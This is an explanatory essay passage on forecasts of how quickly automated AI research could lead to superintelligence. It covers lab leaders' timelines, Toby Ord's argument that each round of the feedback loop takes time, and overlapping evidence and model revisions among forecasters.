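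Laboratory leaders talk more about when automated research will arrive than about how long it will then take to reach strong AI. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reluctantly concluded that AI research will be automated from end to end, and The Decoder reported in May 2026 that he put the chance of an AI successor built without human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, quoted by fasterplease in *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, expects AGI around 2030 but thinks it may need one or two more big breakthroughs. These people see unpublished results, which is a reason to listen to them, but they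 also need to sell products and persuade investors.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, where AI was unreliable at addition in 2023 and has since solved a famous open problem. Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, quotes his argument that both fields reward persistence in making many easy gains. The comparison fits research that can be clearly scored better than open-ended research, at which the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did badly.

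### Ord on the length of each round

The philosopher Toby Ord expects AI progress to slow appreciably from 2027, according to a 2026 Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord also argues that a singularity is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest. He emphasises the generation time, which is how long one pass around the feedback loop takes. A singularity is possible only if this time rapidly approaches zero.

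Suppose each round takes three months and can't be shortened. The first round multiplies AI's efficiency by two, the second by four, the third by eight, and so on. Efficiency then doubles ten times in the first year, 26 times in the second and 42 times in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency remains finite at every date. Ord identifies a class of such growth, between exponential growth and a singularity, and thinks others have neglected it.

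His result is a good reason to distrust models that predict a singularity in a particular year, because experiments and training can't take zero time. It is a weaker reason to expect a modest rise, since algorithmic efficiency has recently doubled about 1.6 times a year and even the first year of this example would be steep by that measure.

### Shared evidence and missing scores

Many of these forecasts draw on the same models and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. One of the 22 authors, the economist Anton Korinek, also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). In that paper's model, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Davidson also worked on several of the growth models described earlier. Metaculus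 is open to anyone, and its forecasters can read all this work, so their median may partly repeat it.

Forecasters also react to the same news, and revisions prompted by one report do not independently confirm each other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that the AI Futures Project and others shortened their timelines after METR's report on Anthropic, much of which was redacted. He adds that Christiano, long the leading gradualist, now expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause. thezvi puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and suggests that people who believed the companies' statements should have changed their minds months earlier.

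No forecast of the gap can be scored yet, because superintelligence hasn't arrived. The closest available check is the AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*, which estimates that events have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That is a respectable record for the period leading up to automated coding, but the scenario could still be badly wrong about what follows. Naam, who doubts that an explosion is near, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be making the same mistake.

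Corrections to the models have sometimes mattered more than new data. When the group replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, its median date for a superhuman coder became roughly three to five years later. About two of those years came from lowering the estimated effect of AI on research before that point, partly because the old model had mistakenly assumed that software research wouldn't get harder. Kokotajlo trusted the new model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and thought the choice of model mattered more than better estimates of its inputs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that experts also disagree about whether progress will accelerate or level off. Because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works, new data may not resolve their disagreement, and an extreme intelligence explosion could be hard to detect or rule out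 in advance.
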